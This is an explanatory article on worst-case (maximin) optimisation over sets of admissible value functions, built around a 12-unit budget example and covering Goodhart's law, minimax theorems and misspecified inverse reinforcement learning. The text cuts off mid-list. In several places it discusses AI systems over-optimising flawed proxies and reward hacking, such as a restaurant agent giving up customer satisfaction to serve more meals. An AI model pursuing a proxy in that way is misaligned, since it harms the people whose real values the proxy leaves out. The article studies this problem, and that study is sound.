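# Misspecified sets of admissible values and worst-case optimisation at their boundaries

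## What an admissible set of values is and how it can be wrong

Worst-case optimisation over values is a method for choosing a plan when nobody can say exactly how to score its outcome. The designer of a decision-making system writes down several scoring rules, and the system looks for the plan whose lowest score across those rules is highest. Operations researchers use the method for problems such as portfolio investment, and AI researchers use versions of it in systems that learn what people want from imperfect evidence. People disagree about whether it protects against the failures of optimising a single flawed measure or only moves them elsewhere.

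A *value function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists usually say "utility function" and machine-learning researchers "reward function". An *admissible set* is the collection of value functions that a system treats as possibly correct or endorsed, and the functions in it are its members. The *true value* is the value function that gives the right verdict on the outcome, whether or not anyone knows it. To apply the method to a plan p, score p with every member of the set A and keep the lowest result. That number is the plan's *floor*:

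floor(p) = the minimum of v(p) over all v in A

*Maximin* means choosing the plan with the best worst case. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*, credit the version for unknown utility functions to Armbruster and Delage. Their paper, *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, considers every utility function that meets stated criteria, such as aversion to risk. A cruder version, used for language models, trains several reward models to predict how people would rate an answer and takes the lowest of their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes this rule among others. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prefer minimax regret, which they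 consider less pessimistic.

### A planner with 12 units to spend

Consider a planner who divides at most 12 units of money among health (x), schooling (y) and open land (z). Spending starts at (3, 3, 3), which leaves 3 units unspent. The planner does not know how to weigh health against schooling, so the admissible set holds the function

w√x + (1−w)√y

for every w from 0.3 to 0.7. The square roots mean that each extra unit does less good than the one before.

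The true value, which the planner does not know, is (√x + √y + √z)/3. It is 1.732 at the start and 2 at the best plan, (4, 4, 4). No choice of w produces this function, because every member of the set gives open land a weight of zero.

When each of the three areas gets the same spending, t units, every member of the set gives √t, which is also the true value. If the town had always split its budget equally among the areas, its records would fit all of these functions perfectly.

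### Why a designer would supply a set

One reason is that people's preferences have gaps. Standard expected utility theory assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote the theory's founders, von Neumann and Morgenstern, calling the assumption "very dubious", and Aumann finding it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Without completeness, a set of functions can replace the single utility function, so that option a is at least as good as option b exactly when every function in the set scores a at least as high as b. Such a set does not always exist, but McCarthy and colleagues show that it does for preferences that satisfy the usual independence and continuity conditions, provided the space of options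 has countable dimension. Lotteries over a finite list of outcomes meet this last condition.

In the planner's case, every member of the set gives (4, 4, 4) a higher score than (3, 3, 3), so the set ranks that pair. It does not rank (5, 3, 3) against (3, 5, 3), since w = 0.7 favours the health-heavy plan and w = 0.3 favours the other. Because the range of w is symmetric, the two plans have the same worst-case score, and maximin treats them as tied even though the set leaves them unranked. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar complaint more generally. It starts from Isaiah Berlin's view that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure, and concludes that methods with several objectives "defer commensuration; they do not eliminate it". That seems right about maximin, since the set records the gaps in someone's preferences and the rule for choosing a plan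 then fills them in.

The gaps are also hard to find in practice. People who supply preference data for AI systems generally have to pick one of two answers, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) holds that this makes the procedure faulty from the outset. Adding a button marked "incomparable" may help less than hoped because, as *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out, it works only if respondents can distinguish incomparability from indifference and uncertainty. So the width of a set inferred from choices will partly reflect how the questionnaire worked.

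Even when people have definite values, a designer may also be unable to infer them from the evidence. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. For instance, if two reward functions produce the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations from the expert can distinguish them. This does no harm if every function that fits leads to the same decision in the intended use, but it matters when the use changes.

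*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a system built around such a change. In its example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot with only grass, dirt and a target in mind, and the robot then meets lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour during training, so the written reward is no evidence about lava. The robot infers a probability distribution over the rewards the engineer might have meant, draws a sample of them, and picks the path with the best worst-case score over the sample. In small grid worlds where 5% of the test cells were lava, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. Results were worse when the robot saw the terrain only through a classifier trained on the safe types.

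The same work identifies a technical problem with maximin. The rule compares scores across members of the set, so the members need a common reference point. Suppose a robot chooses between two actions, and someone recodes the features so that the second action has all zeros. Every member now scores the second action at zero, so the robot will take it unless every member scores the first action higher, even though the recoding didn't change the actions themselves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several repairs, such as setting the starting state's score to zero for every member. The planner's set already has a common reference point, because the weights sum to one and every member therefore scores the start at 1.732.

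The planner uses a set for the simplest reason, which is that she knows what matters but not how much. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) treats this as a standard situation and distinguishes it from the one where the weights are known at planning time. Most work on the problem uses linear weights, as the planner does. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) defends this practice as simple and easy to interpret but notes that linear weights cannot enforce a strict priority of one objective over another. A set made up only of weighted sums therefore excludes the values of a townsperson who puts health strictly before everything else.

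### Proxies and extremal Goodhart

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the true value. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the examples of test scores for education and GDP for welfare. Proxies are often useful, but problems arise when someone optimises them. Goodhart's law comes from Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that later writers have applied the law well beyond his original claim. Their paper uses the term for any case where optimisation breaks the statistical link between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four mechanisms.

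The form of Goodhart's law that matters most here is *extremal Goodhart*, which Garrabrant described earlier in *Goodhart Taxonomy*. People trust a proxy because it tracks the goal in ordinary conditions, but pushing it to an extreme value can create unusual conditions in which it may not. Height correlates with basketball ability, but the tallest person on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two cases. In *model insufficiency*, the proxy is a simplification that was accurate enough over the observed range, and optimisation moves to where the missing terms matter. In a *change in regime*, the relationship itself differs beyond some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was designed for.

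*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the problem to extrapolation and adds that it is hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the tail of the distribution of gaps between goal and proxy, meaning the rare, large gaps, determines whether over-optimising is merely useless or harmful.

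This can happen when the planner drops the set and optimises a single member, w = 0.7. The best plan then spends about 10.1 units on health, 1.9 on schooling and nothing on land. The proxy rises from 1.732 to 2.638, while the true value falls from 1.732 to 1.516. This is model insufficiency, because the proxy omits the √z term, and the planner could not have detected the omission from records of budgets that grew evenly.

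Land ends at zero for a reason that Neth sets out in an argument from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Suppose all the features draw on the same limited resources and the proxy ignores one feature. If a plan leaves any of the ignored feature in place, cutting it a little frees some resources. Using those to increase a feature the proxy does track raises the proxy, so the plan was not optimal for the proxy. An optimal plan therefore reduces the ignored feature to its lowest possible level.

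### Two ways the set can be wrong

The reason to use a set instead of one proxy is that a set can guarantee a lower bound on the true value of every plan. If the true value V is a member of A, then V(p) ≥ floor(p) for every plan p, because floor(p) is the minimum of the members' scores for p. The system doesn't need to know which member is V. The bound also holds if V is a weighted average of members, since an average cannot be lower than the lowest number in it.

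If the set omits the true value of w, the guarantee can fail. The plan from the last example spends 10.1 units on health and 1.9 on schooling. Its lowest score in the planner's set is 1.91, at w = 0.3, but its true score is 1.516, well below that floor. Moving from the starting plan to this one raises the floor from 1.732 to 1.91 but lowers the true score.

This is a failure of *realizability*, the assumption that the truth is one of the hypotheses under consideration. (Realizability can also fail for beliefs about the world, even when they are represented by a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, instead of a single distribution.) Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on this assumption. If the robot perceived terrain as colour values, probably no linear reward over those values would come close to the true one. Zhang and colleagues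 avoid assuming a shape for the utility function partly because a wrong assumption would bias the result. Neth makes the point about sets directly, noting that even a system that does well on many proxies can miss a feature that nobody can measure.

Some omissions are harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, gives the example of an owner who wants three rooms cleaned and cares about them equally. A reward that leaves out only the kitchen never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, even though the owner would rather have two rooms cleaned than one. But Skalse and colleagues prove that once the robot may use any randomised policy, two reward functions that order policies differently will always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless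 one of the functions is constant.

The opposite error is to include members that nobody has reason to endorse. The inequality still holds, because adding members never removes the true one. But each addition can only lower a plan's floor or leave it unchanged, so the guarantee can weaken, and a far-fetched member may set the lowest score for plans that everyone would like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report this effect in their own method, where a robot that avoids lava because some candidate rewards penalise unfamiliar things will also avoid a giant pot of gold. Zhang and colleagues describe excessive caution as a main concern whenever the set is large.

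A set can be too wide in one direction and too narrow in another, so it can admit nonsense and still miss the truth. If the planner widened the range of w to run from 0 to 1, the set would include a function on which schooling is worthless and another on which health is, but still none of its functions would give any weight to open land.

Both errors are defined relative to a true value, but people often have no settled view of what they value. In that case, "true" means what they would endorse. A set omits the true value if it leaves out a value function that the people concerned would accept as a standard for judging the plan, and there may be several such functions. An implausible member is one they would reject. Little of the argument about proxies depends on a single correct function. One of the conditions under which Neth shows that a proxy goes wrong requires only that some states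 are best, and another requires only an ordering of states, which may be incomplete.

### Two meanings of "boundary"

Extremal Goodhart is about outcomes at the edge of what is *feasible*. For the planner, that edge consists of the budget limit, x + y + z = 12, and the lines where spending on something reaches zero. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example in which a goal and a proxy are correlated, but only points inside a large circle around the average are possible. If you draw points at random and keep the one with the highest proxy, drawing more points improves the goal at first. With enough draws, the shape of the circle determines which point is kept, and the correlation hardly matters. That point lies close to the spot on the circle where the proxy is greatest, and there the goal is back to average.

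The edge of the set of *values*, which for the planner is w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, is separate from the edge of the feasible region. Increasing her budget would not change the range of w, and widening that range would not let her buy more. A plan can also lie on an edge of the feasible region without being bad. For example, (4, 4, 4) uses the whole budget and is the best plan. The plan recommended under w = 0.7 uses the whole budget too, but its loss comes from also lying on the line z = 0.

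## Finding which values decide a worst-case plan

A maximin plan usually depends on only a few members of the admissible set. The *binding members* are the ones that give the chosen plan its lowest score, so they are the place to start when explaining why a system chose that plan. They also show what a worst-case optimiser is maximising, which matters for the question about Goodhart's law.

The theory comes from statistics. A biography of Abraham Wald on the University of St Andrews website credits his first paper on statistical decisions, from 1939, with the principle of minimising the maximum risk and the idea of a least favourable prior distribution. The biography adds that opinions differ about how much he owed to von Neumann's 1928 paper on games. The planner choosing a budget without knowing which value function is right faces the same mathematical problem as Wald's statistician, who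 chooses a procedure without knowing which probability distribution produced the data. Statisticians minimise losses, so their results appear here with the signs reversed.

### The lowest score is at an extreme point

A *mixture* of value functions is a weighted average of them, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. Its score for a plan is the same weighted average of the members' scores. So if the plan stays fixed, the score is linear in the mixture. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove the corresponding fact for expected losses. The planner's scores can be written as

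√y + w(√x − √y)

which is a straight line in w. If health gets more than schooling, the line rises and the lowest score is at the smallest w. If schooling gets more, the lowest score is at the largest w. If they get the same, the line is flat and all members agree.

The general argument requires the set to be convex and compact. A set is *convex* if it contains every mixture of its members. A set described by finitely many weights is *compact* if the weights are bounded and the set includes its edges. An *extreme point* of a convex set is a member that is not a mixture of other members. The planner's set has two extreme points, w = 0.3 and w = 0.7.

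Let m be the lowest score that plan p gets from any member, and let v be a member that gives it that score. In a compact convex set of this kind, every member is a mixture of extreme points, so

m = v(p) = λ₁e₁(p) + … + λₖeₖ(p)

where the e's are extreme points and the λ's are positive weights that sum to one. None of the scores on the right can be below m, because m is the lowest. An average of numbers that are all at least m can equal m only if every one of them is m. So each extreme point in the mixture also gives the plan its lowest score. (The result extends to sets with infinitely many dimensions if scores vary continuously with the member.)

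Checking only the extreme points of a set can save a great deal of computing. Suppose a set holds every possible weighting of 12 criteria. Troffaes (2007), in *Finite Approximations To Coherent Choice*, derives an upper bound on the number of probability distributions needed to approximate any set of them. The bound also applies to weightings that sum to one, because they have the same form as distributions. With 12 outcomes and a total error of 0.1, it is about 3 × 10¹⁵. But the set of all weightings has only 12 extreme points, each of which puts all the weight on one criterion.

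An extreme point of a set of value functions can lie in the middle of a parameter's range. Suppose townspeople disagree about which spot on a 10-kilometre riverbank is sacred, and each possible spot gives a value function that scores a building site by its distance from that spot. A site at kilometre 5 gets its lowest score from the function that places the sacred spot at kilometre 5. That function is an extreme point because no mixture of the others reproduces it, but a designer who tested only kilometres 0 and 10 would miss it. The planner needs to test only the ends of her range because her scores are linear in w.

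### The plan is also best for a single mixture

So far the plan has been fixed. To find out what happens when the system chooses the plan, write best(v) for the highest score that any feasible plan gets from v. For every plan p and every member v,

floor(p) ≤ v(p) ≤ best(v)

The highest floor therefore can't exceed the lowest value of best(v). A *minimax theorem* gives conditions under which the two are equal:

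max over p of min over v of v(p) = min over v of max over p of v(p)

Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved a version with fairly weak conditions:

- The plans form a compact convex set, and so do the members.
- For each member, the plans that score at least any given number form a convex set, and the score does not drop suddenly at the limit of a sequence of plans.
- For each plan, the members that give it at most any given score form a convex set, and the score does not jump up at the limit of a sequence of members.

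Sion also showed that the equality needs only one of the two sets to be compact, although there may then be no best plan. The planner's problem meets all the conditions. Her plans are the non-negative amounts that total at most 12, her scores are continuous and have diminishing returns, and they are linear in w.

Now let p\* be a maximin plan, and let v\* be the *least favourable mixture*, meaning the member of the convex set for which best(v) is lowest. If M is the common value of the two sides of the equation, then

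M = floor(p\*) ≤ v\*(p\*) ≤ best(v\*) = M

All the terms in this line must be equal. Since v\*(p\*) = best(v\*), no feasible plan scores higher than p\* on v\*. Since v\*(p\*) = floor(p\*), v\* is a binding member. Grünwald and Dawid prove the equivalent result for losses, that the robust choice is also the best choice against one particular distribution.

This result is uncomfortable in light of Goodhart's law, because a worst-case optimiser maximises a single composite value as hard as a system that started with only that value. The set of admissible values only affects which composite it maximises. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, draws a similar conclusion about people who don't know the relevant probabilities. Someone who follows Wald's rule may have preferences that conflict with expected utility theory, but always chooses as if maximising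 expected utility.

The composite depends on which plans are feasible, however, so it is not a fixed trait of the system. With w from 0.3 to 0.7, the planner's composite has w = 0.5. If the price of schooling doubles, so that each unit of y uses two units of the budget, the maximin plan becomes (4, 4, 0) and the composite has w = 1/3. A planner who simply believed that w = 0.5 would choose (8, 2, 0) at the new prices. An auditor who works out a system's composite in one situation therefore can't assume that it will apply in another.

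### When the plan equalises several members

The composite contains only binding members. If v\* is a mixture of extreme points, its score for p\* is a weighted average of their scores, none of which is below the floor. That average equals the floor, so every extreme point with positive weight must score p\* exactly at the floor. If there are k criteria with weights that sum to one, the composite needs at most k extreme points. The planner has two criteria that matter to her set, so she needs at most two.

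To find the composite in her case, start with the best plan for each w. Land adds nothing to any member's score, so the best plan divides all 12 units between health and schooling. At the best division, moving a little money from one to the other leaves the score unchanged, which requires √x/√y = w/(1−w). Together with x + y = 12, this gives

x = 12w² / (w² + (1−w)²)

best(w) = √(12(w² + (1−w)²))

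| w | Best plan for that w | Its score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (1.86, 10.14, 0) | 2.638 |
| 0.5 | (6, 6, 0) | 2.449 |
| 0.6 | (8.31, 3.69, 0) | 2.498 |
| 0.7 | (10.14, 1.86, 0) | 2.638 |
| 0.8 | (11.29, 0.71, 0) | 2.857 |

For w from 0.3 to 0.7, best(w) is lowest at w = 0.5, so the maximin plan is (6, 6, 0). This plan scores √6, or 2.449, under every member of the set, so every member binds. Grünwald and Dawid call a choice like this an *equalizer rule*. In larger sets, the plan may score the same only under the members that make up the composite, and higher under the rest.

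The composite here is an equal mixture of w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, so it lies in the middle of the set. Neither of those values has (6, 6, 0) as its own best plan. This qualifies the idea that worst-case reasoning pushes a system to the edge of its set of values. The lowest score can always be found at an extreme point, but the function the system is in effect maximising may be one a moderate person would choose. That function is still a proxy. Every member of the set ignores land, so the plan spends nothing on it.

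In this example, any range of w that includes 0.5 gives the same maximin plan, (6, 6, 0). The plan would not change if the planner widened the range to run from 0 to 1 or narrowed it to run from 0.45 to 0.7, so a designer in this position does not need to argue over the exact endpoints.

### When one edge member dictates

Now suppose the planner is more confident that health matters more and lets w run from 0.6 to 0.8. Over this range best(w) rises steadily, so it is lowest at the edge, w = 0.6. The maximin plan is about (8.31, 3.69, 0), which is the best plan for w = 0.6. Its score is 2.498 at w = 0.6, 2.594 at w = 0.7 and 2.690 at w = 0.8, so only w = 0.6 binds.

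A quick test shows whether a single extreme point e decides the worst-case plan, without relying on a minimax theorem. The point e passes if no other extreme point gives e's best plan a lower score than e does. That plan's floor is then best(e), and no plan can have a higher floor, because a plan's floor can't exceed its score on e. The member w = 0.6 passes. In the earlier range, w = 0.3 fails, because its best plan scores 2.638 on w = 0.3 but only 1.910 on w = 0.7.

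Which case the planner gets depends on the slope of best(w), which at any w equals √x − √y for that member's best plan. If best(w) is lowest somewhere inside the range, the slope there is zero, so health and schooling get equal amounts and all members give the plan the same score. If best(w) is lowest at the left edge and rising there, √x is greater than √y, so members with a larger w score the plan higher and only the edge member binds.

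When a member at the edge of the set determines the plan, the position of that edge matters a great deal. Lowering the edge from 0.6 to 0.55 changes the plan to about (7.19, 4.81, 0), while raising the opposite edge from 0.8 to 1 has no effect. So the planner should spend her time checking whether 0.6 is really the lowest defensible weight for health, and very little checking whether 0.8 is the highest.

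### A procedure for larger sets

With more criteria there is no simple curve to inspect, but a standard optimisation program can find the binding members.

1. List the extreme points of the set, v₁ to vₖ.
2. Find the plan p and the largest number t for which every vᵢ(p) is at least t. The number t is the highest possible floor.
3. Mark each extreme point that scores the plan at exactly t, allowing for rounding. These members bind.
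4. Read off the multiplier that the program reports for each constraint. A multiplier measures how fast t would rise if the program relaxed that constraint slightly. Under the conditions of the minimax theorem and with diminishing returns, the multipliers sum to one, and they are the weights in the composite.
5. Maximise the composite separately and check that its best score is also t.

When w can range from 0.3 to 0.7, the multipliers are 0.5 for each endpoint. When w can range from 0.6 to 0.8, they are 1 for w = 0.6 and 0 for w = 0.8.

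The last step is useful even if the program has not found the exact answer, because floor(p) ≤ best(v) for any plan and any mixture. Suppose the program stops early at (6.5, 5.5, 0), which has a floor of 2.406, and the composite w = 0.5 has a best score of 2.449. Then no feasible plan can improve on this floor by more than 0.043, and the designer can decide whether that is close enough.

A designer can also use the multipliers to see which members could be deleted. Removing a member with no weight in the composite leaves the highest floor unchanged, and p\* remains a maximin plan, because the composite that limits every plan's floor is still a mixture of the remaining members. If the member has positive weight, the plan may change substantially. For example, if the planner's list contains only w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, deleting w = 0.3 moves the plan from (6, 6, 0) to (10.14, 1.86, 0).

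### Sets with gaps or missing edges

A designer often supplies a short list of value functions instead of a convex set. The maximin plans are the same whether the set contains only the listed functions or all their mixtures too, because a mixture never scores a plan below the plan's lowest score on the list. In *Equivalent Results in Minimax Theory*, Frenk, Kassay and Kolumbán (2002) use this fact to connect theorems about lists with theorems about mixtures.

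The composite may then be a function that the planner did not admit. If she admits only w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, she still gets (6, 6, 0), which is the best plan for w = 0.5 but not for either admitted function. Someone might object that a plan should be best for at least one admissible function, but that requirement is stricter and sensitive to gaps in the admissible set. Troffaes notes that adding mixtures of the members can change which options meet it. Adding them cannot change the result of a looser rule, which rejects an option only when every member ranks the same alternative above it. The plan (6, 6, 0) fails the stricter requirement but passes the looser one, because no other plan scores higher under both w = 0.3 and w = 0.7.

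If the set leaves out its edge, it may have no binding member. When w must be greater than 0.6, for example, the plan's score keeps falling as w approaches 0.6 but never reaches a minimum. Grünwald and Dawid add the missing edge, which doesn't change the worst-case value because scores are linear in the member. An unbounded set is harder to repair. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) gives the example of all normal distributions with a variance of one, which is not compact because the mean can be any number. He notes that practical problems often allow a restriction to a bounded range, but also proves that minimax solutions exist under much weaker conditions.

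### Jumps, ties and randomised plans

Sion gives an example showing that the minimax equation can fail when scores jump. Plans and members are both numbers from 0 to 1. Member 0 gives a score of 0 to every plan below one half, and member 1 gives a score of 0 to every plan from one half upwards. All other scores are 1. Every plan therefore has a floor of 0, yet every member gives some plan a score of 1. The two sides of the equation are 0 and 1, so the argument for a composite fails.

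Randomising makes the two sides equal in this example. If the decision-maker tosses a fair coin to choose between a plan below one half and a plan above it, the average score is 1 on every member except 0 and 1, where it is 0.5. The floor therefore rises to 0.5. It can't rise further, because every plan scores exactly 0.5 against an equal mixture of members 0 and 1, so both sides equal 0.5. According to Frenk and colleagues, Wald published the general result in 1945. If the list of members is finite and the decision-maker may randomise, the two sides are equal for any collection of plans. Frenk and colleagues also show that this theorem and several later ones follow from von Neumann's original result for finite lists.

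The planner would have a reason to randomise if spending had increasing returns. Suppose the square roots were squares, so that the members were wx² + (1−w)y² with w from 0.3 to 0.7. The even split (6, 6, 0) would have a floor of 36, and spending everything on either health or schooling would have a floor of 43.2. A fair coin toss between all health and all schooling would average 72 on every member.

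But that 72 is an average over both results of the coin toss. Once the coin has landed, the town has a plan with a floor of 43.2 and may have no schools. It is reasonable to care about the average when people repeat a decision many times. If they decide only once and nobody can reverse the decision, a designer could reasonably ignore the average and accept that the worst-case plan may then not be the best plan for any mixture.

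Randomising can also fail to produce a best choice if the set of achievable losses doesn't include all of its boundary. In *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* (2019), Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues describe a forecaster who predicts the probability of an event and of its complement. The loss is the squared error of each prediction, plus 0.5 for each prediction on the wrong side of one half. By giving the event a probability just above one half, the forecaster can get as close as desired to a loss of 0.5 if the event happens and 1.5 if it doesn't, but can never reach those losses exactly. Schervish and colleagues show that a minimax rule and a least favourable prior exist whenever losses are bounded below, and that every minimax rule is best against that prior. To prove this in general, they allow probabilities that need not add up over infinitely many separate events.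 The problem doesn't arise for a designer choosing from a finite list of plans.

Ties are more common in practice. The composite may have several best plans, only some of which are maximin, so finding the composite does not always identify the plan. In an example from Grünwald and Dawid, someone has to guess whether a quantity is 0 or 1 and loses one point for a wrong guess. If every distribution is possible, the least favourable one gives each value a probability of one half. Every way of guessing does equally well against that distribution, but only a fair coin toss has the lowest worst-case loss. A designer should therefore compute the maximin plan directly and use the composite to check it, instead of finding the composite first and accepting whichever of its best plans the program returns.

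### Why some plans go to corners

A *corner* plan gives everything to one objective. Whether plans end up at a corner depends largely on the shape of the trade-off frontier, the curve of best achievable combinations of the objectives. With 12 units to spend, the planner's frontier is a quarter of a circle when her health score √x is plotted against her schooling score √y. On a rounded frontier like this, a small change in the weights makes a small change in the plan. For example, moving w from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the best plan from (6, 6, 0) to (6.24, 5.76, 0).

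If every unit of spending were worth the same as the last, the members would be wx + (1−w)y and the frontier would be a straight line. The best plan would spend everything on schooling at w = 0.49 and everything on health at w = 0.51. Using a set helps only if the set is balanced. With w from 0.3 to 0.7, maximin still chooses (6, 6, 0), because any other division does worse on one of the edge members. With w from 0.6 to 0.8, w = 0.6 determines the plan, which is (12, 0, 0). With the increasing returns of the earlier example, the frontier bends inwards and the maximin plan is at a corner even for w from 0.3 to 0.7, unless the planner randomises.

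Options that serve several objectives at once make the frontier rounder. Suppose spending is worth the same at every level, but the planner can also fund school clinics, where each unit counts as 0.6 units of health and 0.6 units of schooling. Spending all 12 units on clinics scores 7.2 on every member, compared with 6 for an even split between health and schooling. It is the best plan for every w between 0.4 and 0.6, so a modest mistake about the weights does no harm. (All of these values of w are least favourable for the range from 0.3 to 0.7, which shows that the composite need not be unique.)

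A corner plan can be correct. If each unit of health is worth the same however much the town already has, anyone who gives health more than half the weight should want all the money to go there. People distrust such plans because they think that returns diminish, and that a town with twice the health care and no schools is worse than a town with both. A designer who agrees should build diminishing returns into the functions in the set, because taking the worst case over functions that all leave them out will not reliably correct for the omission.

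The planner always spends her whole budget because every member's score keeps rising with health and schooling. This is also separate from the matter of corners. Dividing the 3 unspent units of the starting plan between health and schooling raises every member's score, and therefore the floor, from 1.732 to 2.121. Moving the 3 units from land to health and schooling then raises the floor to 2.449. If the scores for health and schooling levelled off at 4 units each, maximin would not require her to spend the whole budget. Every plan with at least 4 units of each would have a floor of 2, including (4, 4, 4) and a plan that left 4 units in the bank.

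## Checking for values that every member leaves out

The planner's maximin plan, (6, 6, 0), has a floor of 2.449 and passes every step of the procedure for finding binding members. But its true value is 1.633, less than the 1.732 the town started with. The procedure can't detect this loss because it only compares members with each other, and they all treat open land the same way. To find such an error, a designer has to look at what the members have in common.

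### Missing features and wrong formulas

The simplest way to exclude the true value is to forget something people care about. Many methods for learning values start from a list of features and learn a weight for each. This assumes that someone specified the relevant features before deployment, which *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) calls "often unrealistic" in changing human environments. Software can help when a feature is on the list but there is little evidence about it. In earlier work, robots detect such features from statistical patterns in the teaching data. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on this by directing people's attention to those features when asking for their preferences. The method could show the planner that land never varied separately from health in past budgets, but only if someone had already put land on the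 list.

The values in a set can also include the right features but combine them in the wrong formula. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every feature people care about but trade the features off at different rates than people do. They prove that, if the feasible region is bounded, such a proxy can lead an optimiser to any point on the *Pareto frontier*, which consists of the plans in which no feature can rise without another falling. This includes the point on the frontier with the lowest true value. In their example, a restaurant agent whose proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

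The planner's worst points on the frontier are the corners, such as (12, 0, 0), which has a true value of 1.155. Maximising 0.4x + 0.3y + 0.3z leads to that corner. This function includes all three features with nearly the right weights, but because it leaves out diminishing returns, it gives a worse result than the planner's own functions, which ignore land. Worst-case optimisation over a set of such weighted sums leads to the same corner if every member gives health the largest weight.

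Armstrong (2021), in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, describes a similar classification error. Some things are good roughly in proportion to their amount, while others, such as the existence of conscious minds, may be necessary for anything else to matter. An optimiser that treats a necessary thing as tradeable may give it up for more of something else. Armstrong argues that misjudging how many things in a category matter usually does less harm, because it only rescales part of the total.

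### A wrong theory of how people act

Designers often infer values from behaviour, a technique called *inverse reinforcement learning*. It needs a theory of how values produce behaviour, so that the system can reason backwards from what someone did to what they wanted. One common theory is that people always choose the best action. Another, Boltzmann rationality, is that they choose better actions more often.

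Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analyse what happens when the theory is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two value functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the functions rank all policies identically. For a broad class of theories, including Boltzmann rationality, they prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can produce an error of almost any size on this scale. For example, someone who is nearly indifferent acts almost at random, and would still do so if their preferences were reversed. A tiny error in the record could therefore make the system infer the opposite of what they want.

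The results are just as severe if the system assumes the wrong *discount rate*, the factor γ by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add this term to the reward at every step:

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The added terms cancel when they are discounted at γ and summed over a whole path, except for −Φ(starting state), which no action can affect. A learner that assumes γ therefore can't distinguish the original reward from the altered one. But if the person actually discounts at γ′, each later state still contributes (γ − γ′)Φ, discounted at γ′. If the rates differ by 0.01 and Φ is 1,000 in some state, that contribution is 10 units of reward before discounting. The two rewards can then rank policies very differently, and the true reward can't be close to both. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount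 rate or in the model of how actions change the world, however small, removes the guarantee that the learned reward is within a distance of 0.5 of the true one. Errors about how randomly a Boltzmann-rational person acts are harmless.

These worst-case results show what a designer can't guarantee, and typical errors may be much smaller. But they matter for sets because a set inferred with one theory inherits that theory's mistakes. If the theory is Boltzmann rationality and the system knows the person's policy exactly, all the value functions that fit rank policies the same way under the assumed discount rate. A system that also plans with that rate gains nothing by taking the worst case over them, even though the shared ranking may be wrong. A designer could instead combine functions inferred under several discount rates. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate functions might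 remove some of the troublesome pairs, but they add that the restricted set must still contain the true function.

In a milder case, the person acts exactly as the theory predicts for someone with slightly different values, and Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred values then stay close to the truth. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar assumption, which covers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task, and finds that the learned reward then works as well as the expert does in new settings, apart from the usual estimation error. So a designer should ask whether a person's mistakes resemble a small change in values, as well as whether they are small.

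Some mistakes are hard to notice. Suppose the town once spent 8 units on health and 2 on schooling. If the mayor was free to choose, the planner's formula gives w = 2/3. But if a national rule required at least 8 units for health, any w up to 2/3 fits the same budget, and a planner who doesn't know about the rule may exclude the true weight. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study records that lack information the decision-maker had, a problem they consider important in healthcare. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. A designer can then ask whether the expert might have had information of that kind. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) criticises another common assumption, that the way people act stays fixed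 while the system observes them.

### What happens to a feature that no member mentions

A member *mentions* a feature if changing that feature alone can change the member's score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about features that a proxy doesn't mention. Their model has these parts:

- A state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible level.
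- A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and rises strictly in every feature. More of anything therefore uses up shared resources.
- The true value rises strictly in every feature.
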